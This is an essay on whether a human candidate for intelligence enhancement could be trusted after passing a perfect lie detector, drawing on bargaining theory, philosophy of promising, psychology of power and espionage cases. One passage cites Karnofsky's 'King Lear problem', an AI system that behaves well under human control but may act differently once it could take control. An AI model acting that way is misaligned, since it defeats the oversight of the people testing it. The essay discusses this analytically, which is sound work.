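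Powell's condition for a breakdown compares how much power shifts in one period with how much the two sides save by not fighting. In the simplest version, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to go up by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the other side will fight immediately whenever

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

If fighting would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, the condition becomes 0.9Δ > 0.1, so a shift of more than about 11 percentage points is enough. If fighting would destroy half, Δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the declining side will accept any shift.

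In the model, gradual shifts prevent fighting because the declining side loses very little by waiting one more round, so fighting is never clearly worth it. This seems to support Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the intelligence of enhanced people to rise only slowly. But the rising side still gets better terms as it grows stronger. A panel that enhanced people slowly could therefore accept every small change and end up with about as little as if the change had been sudden. Going slowly would help much more if the panel had decided beforehand what would make it stop, and could still stop when that happened.

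Fearon notes, however, that a rising state may have its own reasons to limit its new strength, since other states might otherwise attack it. In the nineteenth century, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. A candidate who understood the commitment problem and wanted the panel to go ahead would have a similar reason to ask for limits on herself.

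The models assume that states care only about what they get. People are often less selfish than that, and the equal-split example works only if we ignore this.

### Knowing what someone intends now

Some scholars of international relations make a broader argument that does not depend on calculations about shares. Sebastian Rosato, in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), argues that great powers cannot be confident about each other's present intentions and can be far less confident about future ones. Even if a government knew what another was planning, the plan could change. New leaders may take over, or the same leaders may reconsider, and a shift in power or a new technology gives them reason to change course.

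In *The Gathering Storm*, John Mearsheimer (2010) argues, with China in mind, that nobody can know who will be running a country's foreign policy in five or ten years, let alone what they will want. He also thought that China's peaceful conduct up to then revealed little, because China still lacked the military strength to cause much trouble. Anyone judging a candidate by her conduct before enhancement faces the same difficulty.

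A perfect lie detector would remove doubt only about present intentions, but some doubts about future intentions don't apply to a single person. Orhan Irfan (2023), reviewing Rosato's later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, questions whether a state can have intentions the way an individual does. The candidate is an individual, and no election will replace her, so the panel can set aside Mearsheimer's point about unknown successors. It still has to worry that she will reconsider because her power has grown.

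A shift in power can change how someone acts without changing their goals. One of the letters in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if China's goals have stayed the same, it has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown. The letter replies to an article that reads Chinese statements as evidence of lasting intentions, and the dispute continues. Both sides could be partly right, because a government can want the same things for decades and act quite differently once acting becomes less dangerous.

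Rosato's pessimism has many critics, four of whom answered his original article in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Correspondence*. *Against Optimism*, a chapter of Rosato's book, lists the main arguments on the other side, including that several weak clues can together be a dependable guide. Rosato shows that nobody can be sure of another's future intentions, but people can still know something about them. The research on healthy eating found that a steady intention can stay informative for years. The panel needs to know how much a present intention is worth as evidence about the future, and Rosato's argument establishes only that it falls short of certainty.

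Brandon Yoder's *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) argues that a state can reassure others about its goals, but that this is harder than convincing them it will fight. A state with hostile goals often cooperates while others are strong enough to constrain it, so its good behavior may reveal little about how it will act once it grows stronger and those constraints weaken. Growing power therefore makes a state's promises of restraint less believable, but it makes its threats more believable because the state will be more willing to fight in future.

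Yoder also points out that the most prominent ways to reassure others are dangerous even for a harmless state, because they tend to leave it more vulnerable. Harmless states may therefore hold back from using them, which makes it easier for hostile states to pass for harmless.

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo explains that, in the usual theory, observers should ignore "cheap talk", because an actor with bad intentions can say the same things as one with good intentions. They should look instead for actions that use up resources or severely constrain what the actor can do later. A perfect detector would make a truthful statement about present intentions credible, because a liar couldn't make the same statement undetected. But the statement still wouldn't constrain the speaker afterward, as some actions would. If the candidate gives somebody else a veto over her work, for example,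 she shows that she is willing to be checked and also becomes subject to the veto.

### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a billionaire who offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will receive a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A perfectly accurate brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink it.

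Most people would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars, so the offer sounds easy to accept. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to. You can see this tonight, and it is hard to intend something that you fully expect to have no reason to do. Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit them; they need reasons for the act itself.

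The scanner detects what a person intends at midnight. Someone could sincerely intend to drink the toxin, collect the money, then change her mind the next morning and not drink it, without having deceived anyone. If the billionaire wanted the toxin drunk, paying for the intention would be a poor way to achieve that, however accurate the scanner was. The panel's test also comes before the act, since the candidate is enhanced after she passes and keeps her promise, if at all, later still. But unlike the billionaire, the panel wants the act, and the intention matters to it only as evidence that the act will follow.

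If Kavka is right, a clear-headed person who cares only about money and comfort can't pass his test, but some less clear-headed people might. One may not have considered whether she will have any reason to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. Another, strongly motivated by the million dollars, may have convinced herself that she has a reason to drink it, perhaps that it would be an interesting experience. A test that rewards an intention can therefore select for people who are confused about what they will do, as well as people who will follow through.

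Kavka's rules forbid hiring a hypnotist, arranging to forget the relevant facts, or setting up an outside incentive, such as a contract to give away more than a million dollars if you don't drink. Such a contract would remove the puzzle, because it would give you an excellent reason to drink tomorrow and so make it easy to intend to tonight. The panel has no reason to forbid the candidate such arrangements, and should probably encourage them.

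### The driver who can tell

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The man has no money with him, so he promises the only other driver nearby, a stranger, a large reward once she has driven him home. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows that he never does what will be worse for him, and that paying her will be worse for him once he is home. He therefore knows that he would break the promise. She can tell, so she drives off without him, and he ends up worse off than if he had been trustworthy.

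Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of the case in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), where the driver wants $1,000 and can detect lies with 99% accuracy. They argue that a rational traveler will pay after reaching the city, since travelers who would pay get rescued. Their argument works if the driver's judgment depends on what the traveler will do, but a lie detector responds to what the traveler believes he will do. This makes no difference for Parfit's man, because his beliefs about what he will do are correct.

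Suppose the stranded traveler is wrong about how she will act once she is home. She is cold, frightened and very grateful to the driver, and she has always thought of herself as someone who pays her debts. She says she will pay and does not blush, because she means it. At her front door, the reward seems very large for a forty-minute drive. She reflects that the driver was coming this way anyway and was rather rude about the luggage, and she offers to cover the gas instead of paying the reward.

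A driver who could see the future would have left her in the desert. The two kinds of driver disagree about two of the four possible travelers:

| Traveler | Believes she will pay | Will pay | Driver who detects lies | Driver who predicts conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadfast | Yes | Yes | Takes her | Takes her |
| Liar | No | No | Leaves her | Leaves her |
| Self-deceived | Yes | No | Takes her | Leaves her |
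| Self-doubting | No | Yes | Leaves her | Takes her |

The self-deceived traveler even gains from her mistake. She gets home and keeps her money, which is the best outcome open to any of the four.

The story doesn't require the traveler's values to change, unlike another of Parfit's cases, in which a young Russian nobleman expects to lose his ideals. She cares about money and honor exactly as much at her front door as she did in the desert, but she had never found out which she cared about more.

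### Deciding to be bound

Parfit's stranded man knows he will not pay, and he cannot get home unless he becomes someone who would. Philosophers disagree about whether he could make this change just by reasoning well.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues that people disposed to keep bargains with others of the same kind do better than people who always take what they can get, because others can partly see their disposition and choose to deal with them. He concludes that it is rational to adopt this disposition, and that if so, it is also rational to act on it, even when breaking the bargain would bring a greater benefit.

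Parfit argues that even if it is wise to become a person who always pays as promised, paying can still be a mistake from a selfish point of view. He describes a man who, while his house is being robbed, takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. The robber's threats become useless because the man no longer responds to them. Taking the drug was sensible, but the things he does under its influence are still irrational.

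Gauthier later gave a narrower rule in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). Someone who has given an assurance should keep it if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never given it. The traveler should pay, because being at home with less money is better than being in the desert. In the example of the equal split, the rising party would have got 0.4 if nobody had trusted her, so she should accept 0.5 rather than take 0.7.

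A candidate who really lived by this rule would be safer than one who did not, but the rule has an awkward exception. If she comes to believe that keeping her promise will lead to a catastrophe, she may judge that keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had never promised, and the rule then no longer requires her to keep it. Gauthier's argument also depends on other people being able to see her disposition, and the detector shows them only what she believes about it.

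Richard Holton's book on willpower, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), describes resolutions as intentions that people form to withstand desires they expect to have later. Holton points out that temptation often changes a person's judgment as well as her desires. A smoker who reconsiders her resolution when somebody offers her a cigarette will probably conclude that one cigarette would be fine. Holton thinks it can be rational for her not to reconsider at all. If the candidate treats her promise the same way, she never compares 0.5 with 0.7.

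Holton allows that it can be reasonable to reconsider a resolution when circumstances have changed in ways it was not meant to deal with. Little has changed for a smoker at a party, but almost everything will have changed for an enhanced person, and she could probably always find some development she had not considered when she promised. Some of these developments would be good reasons to reconsider, but she would have to tell them apart from excuses while power might be affecting her judgment.

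In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić asks whether people may sincerely promise to do something when they have evidence that they might not do it. Couples, for example, promise to stay together for life although they know how many marriages end in divorce. Marušić defends them, arguing that if keeping the promise is up to a person and she has good reason to keep it, she can settle the question by deciding, and she may believe that she will keep it because she has decided to. If she consulted the statistics instead, she would be treating her own conduct as if it were somebody else's. White thinks that imperfect people should take account of how they predictably go wrong, so he would presumably want her to look at the statistics too.

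If Marušić is right, a candidate who says "I will never use this against you" may be neither deceiving herself nor being careless, even if most people in her position would break that promise. This is a good defense of the candidate, but it makes her sincerity less useful to the panel, because she has deliberately based her confidence on her decision and her reasons for it, not on how people like her usually behave. The panel can't make that decision for her, so it has to predict what she will do, and the broken promises of similar people are still evidence.

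### Someone who simply wants to keep her word

These cases all assume a person who cares only about what she gets. Many people care about other things too, and someone who values keeping promises for their own sake doesn't face the problem in this form. Suppose keeping her promise is worth *v* to the rising party. Keeping to the equal split then gives her 0.5 + *v*, while breaking it still gives her 0.7, so she will keep it whenever *v* is more than 0.2. She doesn't need a theory of rational dispositions to do this, and neither does the trustworthy traveler, who pays the driver because she owes the money.

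Vanberg's experiment on promises is good evidence that people like this exist. Kavka's puzzle would also be easier for such a person if the billionaire asked her to promise to drink the toxin. His scanner checks only for an intention, and changing one's mind about an intention wrongs nobody.

The detector can help here too, since the panel can ask the candidate whether she values keeping her word for its own sake and exclude anyone who says yes without believing it. But *v* has to be large enough and stay large enough. Suppose the rising party becomes so strong that she could take everything without losing anything. Breaking the promise would then give her 1, and *v* would have to be more than 0.5. A woman with a *v* of 0.4 would have kept her word earlier, when she could gain only 0.2 by breaking it, but would break it now.

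Her attachment to her word could also fade. If *v* starts at 0.5 and falls by 10% a year, it will be below 0.2 after nine years, and then even the original temptation will outweigh it. She would still have been sincere on the day of the test, and right about how much she cared at the time.

A candidate's reasons for valuing promises also matter. Some people keep promises because they want others to trust them, or because they could not bear to lose their friends' respect. These are decent motives, but they depend on needing other people, and an enhanced person may need others less. Some keep promises because they think doing so usually leads to better results, but that gives them no reason to keep a promise they are convinced will make things worse. The most useful candidate would be someone who thinks she owes it to people not to take control of their lives, even when she is sure she knows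 best.

Few people have found out whether they would keep a promise when strongly tempted to break it. A candidate who has kept every promise she ever made may never have been offered much to break one. She can sincerely report that her word matters to her, but how long it will keep mattering, and how large a temptation she will resist, depends partly on what gaining power does to people.

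## What gaining power does to conduct

People who say that power corrupts may mean any of three things. Power can let someone do things she couldn't do before, reveal motives she already had, or change her motives. All three claims imply that someone who kept her promises when she was weak may break them once she is strong, which is probably why people fail to distinguish them. But they differ in what the panel could have learned about her beforehand.

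### Access, exposure and change

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, set out a model that helps to keep the claims apart. A leader divides money between herself and her followers. If she takes more than people consider acceptable, the outcome is worth

L + l × x − c × (x − n)

to her. L is what she starts with, x is how much extra she takes, and l is what each unit of it brings her. The social norm n is the most that people would accept, and c is how bad she feels about each unit beyond it. She will therefore go beyond the norm if l is greater than c.

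Suppose (with invented numbers) that a woman's c is 6 and her l is 5, so she stays within the norm. If power then gives her a more profitable way to cheat, which raises l to 12, she will cheat although she hasn't changed; this is a case of access. Another woman's c has always been 3, but a supervisor kept her from taking too much. Once she has no supervisor, her conduct reveals what she was always like. Power changes a motive only if it lowers c itself, say from 6 to 4. Bendahan and colleagues assume that it does, because earlier research suggests that powerful people care less about norms and notice less of the harm they cause.

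The panel is most likely to identify the woman whose c was always 3. If she knows how little the norm matters to her, she has to lie about it, and the detector catches the lie. If she doesn't know, people who have seen her unsupervised may be able to tell the panel. The panel could ask about the larger temptation only if it knew in advance what that temptation would be. If power is going to change the candidate's motives, there may be nothing to find beforehand, because even a correct measurement of all her present motives would give a c of 6.

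### The honest revolutionary

In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed an evolutionary explanation for why power corrupts. He argues that among our ancestors, people who used power to get more mates and more food for their children left more descendants. But a man does not become chief by saying he wants more wives, and people do not lie well enough to hide such a plan reliably. Natural selection would therefore have favored young men who honestly believed that the old rulers were corrupt and that the tribe needed new ones. Such a man persuades people because he means what he says. Once he rules, he enjoys power and feels he deserves some reward for his work, and he may still believe he keeps power for everyone's good.

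According to the theory of strategic self-deception, a person may keep the truth outside awareness. Yudkowsky's revolutionary, by contrast, has no plan to abuse power, even subconsciously, only a disposition to enjoy it that nothing has yet triggered. In his case, gaining power does something between revealing a motive and changing one. He would pass a perfect lie detector test, and a device that searched his unconscious mind for hidden plans would find none.

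In a follow-up essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues that a person's impression that seizing power would be righteous and altruistic is weak evidence that it would be, because human brains may produce that impression whether or not it is true. He therefore recommends a rule against cheating to seize power, even for the good of the tribe. A candidate who had really adopted this rule would distrust the judgment most likely to make her break her promise.

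He also thinks people can resist the temptation. He describes realizing that he could publish a one-sided account of a journalist who had treated him badly, feeling a surge of pleasure at the thought, and suppressing it within a few minutes. That was a small temptation. He warns that people who have resisted power should not conclude that they can be trusted with it.

In the same essay, he treats the tendency to be corrupted by power as a specific human adaptation that a well-designed AI would lack, though enhanced humans would presumably have it. He and Soares count ordinary human brain architecture as an advantage of the enhancement plan, but on this argument it is also a reason to worry.

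It would support Yudkowsky's explanation if people chosen at random to hold power became more self-serving than people who were not chosen, if the change surprised them, and if it appeared in many kinds of society. Evidence that powerful people particularly favored their own families and love lives would be stronger support than evidence of general carelessness, which can be explained without evolution. It would count against his explanation if most corrupt rulers had been selfish all along, or if randomly chosen people behaved no worse after gaining power. Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that hunter-gatherer bands seem to have been fairly egalitarian, with the men preventing any one of them from rising too far above the rest. If so, our ancestors had few opportunities to profit from ruling. A general tendency to test what one can get away with might also explain much of the same behavior.

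*Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016), a blog post about the psychologist Dacher Keltner's research, describes a pattern much like the one Yudkowsky predicts. In well-functioning groups, considerate people are more likely than bullies to gain power, but they tend to become more self-regarding once they have it. This does not show whether the cause is evolutionary, but the cause matters less to the panel than the pattern.

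People who have gone through such a change sometimes describe it in similar terms. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, by Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, quotes Andy Fastow, the former chief financial officer of Enron, an energy company that collapsed after a huge accounting fraud. Fastow says he never set out to commit a crime and thought he was doing a good thing. He had an incentive to say this afterward whether or not it was true, and nobody had a perfect lie detector to test it.

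### Good behavior under someone else's authority

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes what he calls the King Lear problem in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. An AI system's good behavior while humans are in control is a poor guide to what it will do once it could take control itself. Karnofsky compares the people testing it to Shakespeare's King Lear, who has to decide how much power to give each of his daughters before he abdicates. The testers can't test this directly, because they would no longer be in charge in the situation they need to know about.

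Nearly everybody can be expected to behave well under supervision, so good behavior there is weak evidence of loyalty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of candidates are loyal, and that 99% of the loyal ones and 95% of the others behave well for as long as someone can punish them. A long record of good behavior then raises the chance that a candidate is loyal only from 80% to 81%.

Karnofsky distinguishes this from the Lance Armstrong problem, named after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while expertly hiding his use of banned drugs. A perfect lie detector would have exposed Armstrong with one question. It would also have exposed the two daughters who win their shares of Lear's kingdom by declaring love they do not feel. But it would not have helped Lear if they had meant every word and changed only after he gave up the throne.

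### Leaders who broke their own rule

Psychologists can run a small version of the test Karnofsky has in mind by giving randomly chosen people power over other people's money. In the first of two experiments, Bendahan and colleagues appointed 162 business students at a Swiss university as leaders. The leaders could keep a division of money that slightly favored them, give up a little to make it more equal, or choose a selfish option that gained them 50 points and cost their followers a total of 60. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a very selfish option, which gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180. The followers were in the same room, but nobody knew who was leading whom.

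About 39% of leaders with one follower and no very selfish option chose selfishly. The figure was 61% with three followers, 59% with the very selfish option, and 78% with both.

The second experiment is closer to the panel's situation, because participants first said what a responsible leader should do. Before anyone knew who would lead, 81% said a leader should keep the standard division, 16% preferred the more equal one, and only 3% endorsed the selfish option. The experimenters told everybody these results. Then 168 of the students each made 15 decisions as leaders, in three stages of five. All began with one follower, but a randomly chosen 72 got two more in the second stage and could also choose the very selfish option in the third.

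| Stage | Leaders who gained power | Chose selfishly all five times | Same figure for other leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One follower | 20% | 14% |
| 2 | Three followers | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | Three followers and the very selfish option | 39% | 15% |

The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and the rise between the first two stages could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The contrast is starker when leaders' conduct is compared with what they had said earlier. Among those who had not endorsed the selfish option, 81% of the leaders who gained power (54 of 67) broke their stated standard by choosing it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of those who did not gain power (50 of 94).

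When the students said what a leader should do, they had little reason to lie, and a perfect sincerity detector would probably have passed nearly all of them. But they had not promised to follow that standard themselves, and a promise might have led some of them to follow it. Also, over half broke their own standard without gaining any power.

Weeks before the experiment, the students had filled in a personality questionnaire that included a scale for honesty. Students who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from becoming more selfish as their power grew. With 168 leaders, the study could have missed a modest protective effect. Selfishness increased most among leaders who started with high testosterone.

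These results show that power can lead people to break their own rules, but they do not establish that it changes what people want. The very selfish option tripled what a leader could gain in each round, from about one dollar to about three, so the larger temptation probably caused some of the rise in the third stage. Adding followers did not increase the leader's gain, but it spread the loss, so each follower lost 20 points instead of 60. Leaders may have felt they were hardly hurting anyone. Bendahan and colleagues compare this to politicians who raid public funds at a tiny loss to each taxpayer. An enhanced person who took a little influence from each of several billion people could likewise tell herself she was hardly hurting anyone.

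Other studies provide more direct evidence that power changes how people think. *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (Giurge et al., 2019) used a similar game and found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way. Having more ways to divide the money allowed leaders to act more selfishly. Mead (2018) tested whether power makes people more narcissistic and found that it increased feelings of entitlement among people with high testosterone.

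People may also revise their standards after they act. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* cites an experiment in which the economists Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval asked people how to divide money fairly in several games, had them play the games for real a week later, and then asked again. People tended to change their idea of fairness to fit what they had done, and those who had been selfish from a strong position did this most. If the candidate did the same, she might break her promise and then sincerely believe that she had kept it, and testing her again with the perfect detector would show only that she believed it.

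### Why power might loosen restraint

The leading psychological theory of power, proposed by Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson in 2003, describes how power can change people's conduct; their values need not change. Powerful people can get more of what they want and have less to fear from others. In this theory, that activates a general tendency to approach, meaning to pursue rewards. People without power face more threats and punishments, which activates an opposing tendency to inhibit, meaning to hold back and watch for trouble. The theory therefore predicts that powerful people will be in better moods, pay more attention to rewards, think more automatically and act with less restraint.

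A junior researcher who thinks her director is making a terrible mistake will consider how he might react, and may say nothing. If she becomes director, she no longer has to consider this, and she overrules people as soon as she disagrees with them. She wanted to do so before, but fear or politeness stopped her. On this theory, power mostly reveals motives, but it also makes rewards more noticeable, so a motive that was weak when she had to hold back could become strong enough to determine what she does.

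*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 813 samples with 269,534 participants, concludes that the evidence supports the theory well, although power increases approach more than it reduces inhibition. Power seems to affect behavior mainly through people's feelings, and less through their attention or thinking. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) points out that psychologists had long assumed the opposite. The role of feelings is a problem for the panel, since people are often poor at predicting how they will behave in an emotional state they are not in.

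Boldness does not imply betrayal, since someone who speaks first in meetings and worries less about criticism may also be quicker to stop an abuse. Holding power can even make people more cautious. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *权力接近−抑制行为理论*, a Chinese-language meta-analysis of 154 articles, found that having power directly increases restraint but also makes people feel powerful, which reduces it. How powerful people felt predicted their behavior better than how much power they had. Someone with only a little power who feels invulnerable might therefore behave more recklessly than someone who has great responsibilities and is keenly aware of them.

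The evidence on selfishness is more mixed than the evidence on boldness. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found that a temporary sense of power had no significant overall effect on how helpful, generous or cooperative people were. But *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) found that people with more power behave less ethically. Both results can be right, because a person can give as much to charity as before and still cheat more. Some of the studies of unethical behavior may also have found this link because unscrupulous people are keener to get power.

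Wealth is different from power, though researchers have sometimes cited the bad behavior of upper-class people as evidence about power. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that across more than 1,100 results, people of higher social class were slightly more generous and cooperative.

### Weaknesses of the experiments

Many of these experiments don't give participants any power. In a typical one, described in Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic*, Adam Galinsky and colleagues used a method called priming. They asked half of 66 participants to write about a time when they had power over someone, and the other half to write about a time when someone had power over them. The participants then went to another room and divided up lottery tickets. Remembering power is different from having it, and participants may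 guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly.

Such studies have also replicated poorly. In 2006, Galinsky and colleagues reported that people primed with power were worse at taking another person's perspective. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten psychology experiments at many universities, tried one of their experiments with a far larger sample in 2016 and found essentially no effect. In the meta-analysis by Zhu and colleagues, 66 of the 106 results came from asking people to recall or imagine power, and their average effect on helpfulness was close to zero. But the average was also close to zero (−0.10 standard deviations) for the 29 results in which experimenters assigned people to roles with more or less power, so priming cannot be the only reason why the overall effect was so small.

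This section leaves out a well-known paper on power and hypocrisy, *Moralizing in Reasoning, Immorality in Behavior* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010), although its topic bears directly on the panel's problem. In 2011, it emerged that Diederik Stapel had fabricated data in many of his studies. Even if the data in this paper are genuine, readers have no good reason to rely on them, because Bendahan and colleagues tested much the same idea with real power and real money.

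Their experiments have limits too. The leaders in the second experiment earned $59 on average, held power for part of a morning, and faced no risk of being caught. Lasting power over people's lives might have much larger effects, since leaders would have more to gain and more time to form habits. Or it might make them more careful because the harm would be obvious. Researchers could not ethically test this in a laboratory.

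### People who use power well

Most parents, doctors and judges do not exploit their power over people who can do little about it. In the Swiss experiment, too, about one in five of the leaders who gained power never chose selfishly afterward, although they would have faced no penalty beyond a guilty conscience. If some people reliably use power well, the panel would only have to find them.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues think whether power makes people more selfish depends on their moral identity, or how far being a moral person is part of their sense of self. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment in which feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more selfish and people with a strong one less selfish. Power seemed to make the first group less alert to the moral side of a decision and the second group more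 alert to it. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* makes the general point that a decent person who gains power becomes nicer.

This is the most hopeful finding for the panel, because moral identity exists before enhancement and the panel could ask about it. But people may sincerely overrate this quality in themselves, as some participants in Batson's coin experiments may have done. Bendahan and colleagues' results are also discouraging, because they did not find that honesty protected people. However, honesty and moral identity are different traits, and DeCelles and colleagues studied people's sense of power rather than increases in actual power. Either difference might explain why only DeCelles and colleagues found a protective effect.

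What people are thinking when they gain power may also affect how they behave. According to SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Lamprinakos and colleagues found in 2024 that power can increase or decrease cheating by strengthening whatever thoughts about it a person already has. That might justify reminding the candidate of her responsibilities just before enhancement, but she may not have the same thoughts five years later.

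Conduct also differs with a person's relationships to others. *The interplay between social identification and social power within groups* describes a study of leaders and an experiment in which powerful people felt more responsible than powerless people if they identified strongly with a group that included both. Zhang and Wei found that status, the respect a person gets from others, was associated with more ethical behavior, while power was not. A respected manager may have more to lose from cheating than one people merely have to obey.

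Power's effect on conduct also depends on whether anyone is watching. Zhu and colleagues found that power made people considerably more helpful when others could see their behavior (by 0.75 standard deviations). When others could not, power seemed to make people less helpful (by 0.37), although chance could just about explain that result. Power also increased helpfulness when the appeal for help mentioned some benefit to the helper (by 0.72), but not when it mentioned only the benefit to others. These figures need some caution because four of the ten results for visible behavior appear to be two experiments counted twice, and the paper lists confidence intervals for several studies that do not contain the reported effects. Still, the other six results for visible behavior are all in the same direction.

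An enhanced person could lose these outside supports even if her character stayed the same, because her colleagues may struggle to check her work and she may need their respect less. If she also came to see the unenhanced as a separate group, she might feel less responsible for them while her power over them grew.

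## Cleared insiders who later spied and leaders who stayed past their terms

In the laboratory studies of power, people given authority for a morning broke their own standards for a few dollars. Outside the laboratory, governments have given millions of people access to secrets, and voters have elected politicians who had accepted a limit on how long they would serve. These people held their positions for much longer than the experiments lasted, and some had decades to change. They were not enhanced, and nobody tested whether they were sincere at the start, so their records are only a rough guide to what the candidate might do.

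### People who turned after the government cleared them

Anyone who handles classified information for the US government normally needs a security clearance. Investigators look into her background, officials decide whether to trust her, and she signs an agreement not to disclose secrets. PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research center on personnel security, keeps a database of Americans known to have betrayed that kind of trust. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 of them, including 186 who committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which mostly means passing national security secrets to a foreign government, or trying to.

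When they began spying, 134 of the 186 (72%) held a clearance, and another ten used what they had learned under an earlier one. So the government had judged most of them trustworthy before they spied. That does not prove they were loyal at the time, since someone could apply for a clearance while planning to abuse it. But Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, conclude from 150 cases that very few people did this. Most decided to spy later, because of an opportunity, a need or an event in their lives. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, also considers deciding later more common. These judgments come from case histories, many pieced together from press reports, and not from measurements of what anyone intended when they were hired.

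A perfect lie detector would have caught the exceptions, who were already working with a foreign intelligence service when they applied for government jobs. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez as a graduate student in 1983, before she worked for a series of government agencies. It also told Kendall Myers to look for a job with access to secrets, and he found one at the State Department. Chinese agents paid Glenn Shriver $70,000 while he applied to the State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), but neither hired him. Such people may be few, but Myers and his wife spied for about 30 years, so excluding even one such person would have been valuable.

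Harold Nicholson seems to have been one of the majority who turned later. He joined the CIA as an officer in the 1980s, ran one of its foreign stations, and later trained new officers. In June 1994 he began selling secrets to Russia, which he blamed on a bitter and costly divorce. He received more than $300,000 and gave the Russians the names and assignments of all the trainees he had worked with. In October 1995 he failed a routine polygraph test, and investigators began examining his travel and finances. The FBI arrested him a year later. From prison, he trained his 22-year-old son to meet the Russians on his behalf and collect a "pension" he thought they owed him.

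If his divorce really did turn Nicholson, a perfect detector would have correctly passed him when he joined, because he would have meant what he said. The polygraph that exposed him came more than a year after he began spying. His explanation calls for a little caution, though, because divorce is a more sympathetic reason than greed, and Herbig notes that caught spies tend to see their past intentions in a generous light.

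Many others also turned in mid-career. Herbig and Wiskoff found that the most damaging spies had generally held positions of trust for some years, while many of the young servicemen who tried to spy in the 1980s failed almost at once. Of the 67 people in Herbig's database who began spying in 1990 or later, about half were at least 40. Age is an imperfect guide to how long someone had held a clearance, and some of the 67 never had one, but these ages are consistent with the idea that most of them had not planned to spy from the start.

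### What had happened to them

Herbig describes a common pattern in which a personal problem builds up for months and then a smaller event prompts the person to spy. Someone going through a divorce may be coping until another lawyer's bill arrives. Of the 209 people, 68 had trouble with debt, 20 had recently begun an affair and 19 had separated or divorced. An earlier edition, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008), found that 57 of 173 spies had gone through a personal upheaval, good or bad, in the six to eight months before they started spying.

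That last figure is hard to interpret. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that most people have ups and downs in any eight-month period, and nobody compared the spies with loyal colleagues. The true number was also probably higher, because the press reports the private lives of famous spies in detail but says little about obscure ones. These events may have pushed some people into spying, but many people get divorced without becoming spies.

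Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209, or about half. Another 52 put a different country or cause first, and 27 acted mainly out of resentment, usually about how an employer had treated them. Heuer, who worked on security research for the Defense Department, reports that about three-quarters of the cleared Americans arrested for spying over a 20-year period had volunteered or joined a friend who had, rather than being corrupted by foreign agents.

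Ordinary troubles led all of the spies to become disloyal, with no change in their abilities. An enhanced person may never be short of money, but resentment or a rival loyalty could easily lead her to do the same.

Employers' security checks sometimes added to the pressure on insiders. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer working on stealth aircraft, was deep in debt after his marriage failed. He feared that an upcoming routine review of his clearance would uncover the debts and that he would lose his job, so in 1984 he offered to sell documents to the Soviet Union to pay them off. The FBI intercepted him. A panel that plans to retest the candidate should consider what she will expect to happen if she reports a problem.

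Jeffrey Carney, an unhappy young Air Force sergeant in Berlin, told his supervisors that he no longer wanted access to secrets and that they should take away his clearance. He would have been hard to replace, so they sent him to counseling and left him in the job. He began visiting East Berlin, where East German agents treated him kindly, and he supplied them with secrets for years. Twice, a colleague walked in while he was photographing documents, apologized for disturbing him, and left. A sincerity detector would not have helped his supervisors, because he had already given them an honest warning.

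### How rare spying was

These people were extremely unusual. Herbig and Wiskoff count 35 Americans known to have been spying or trying to in 1985, the worst year on record. At the time, 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances, which works out to about one for every 120,000 clearance holders. The comparison is loose, since some of the 35 had no clearance and some worked for agencies outside the Defense Department. It also covers a single year, whereas the panel needs the candidate to stay loyal for life. But Taylor and Snow (2010) estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason.

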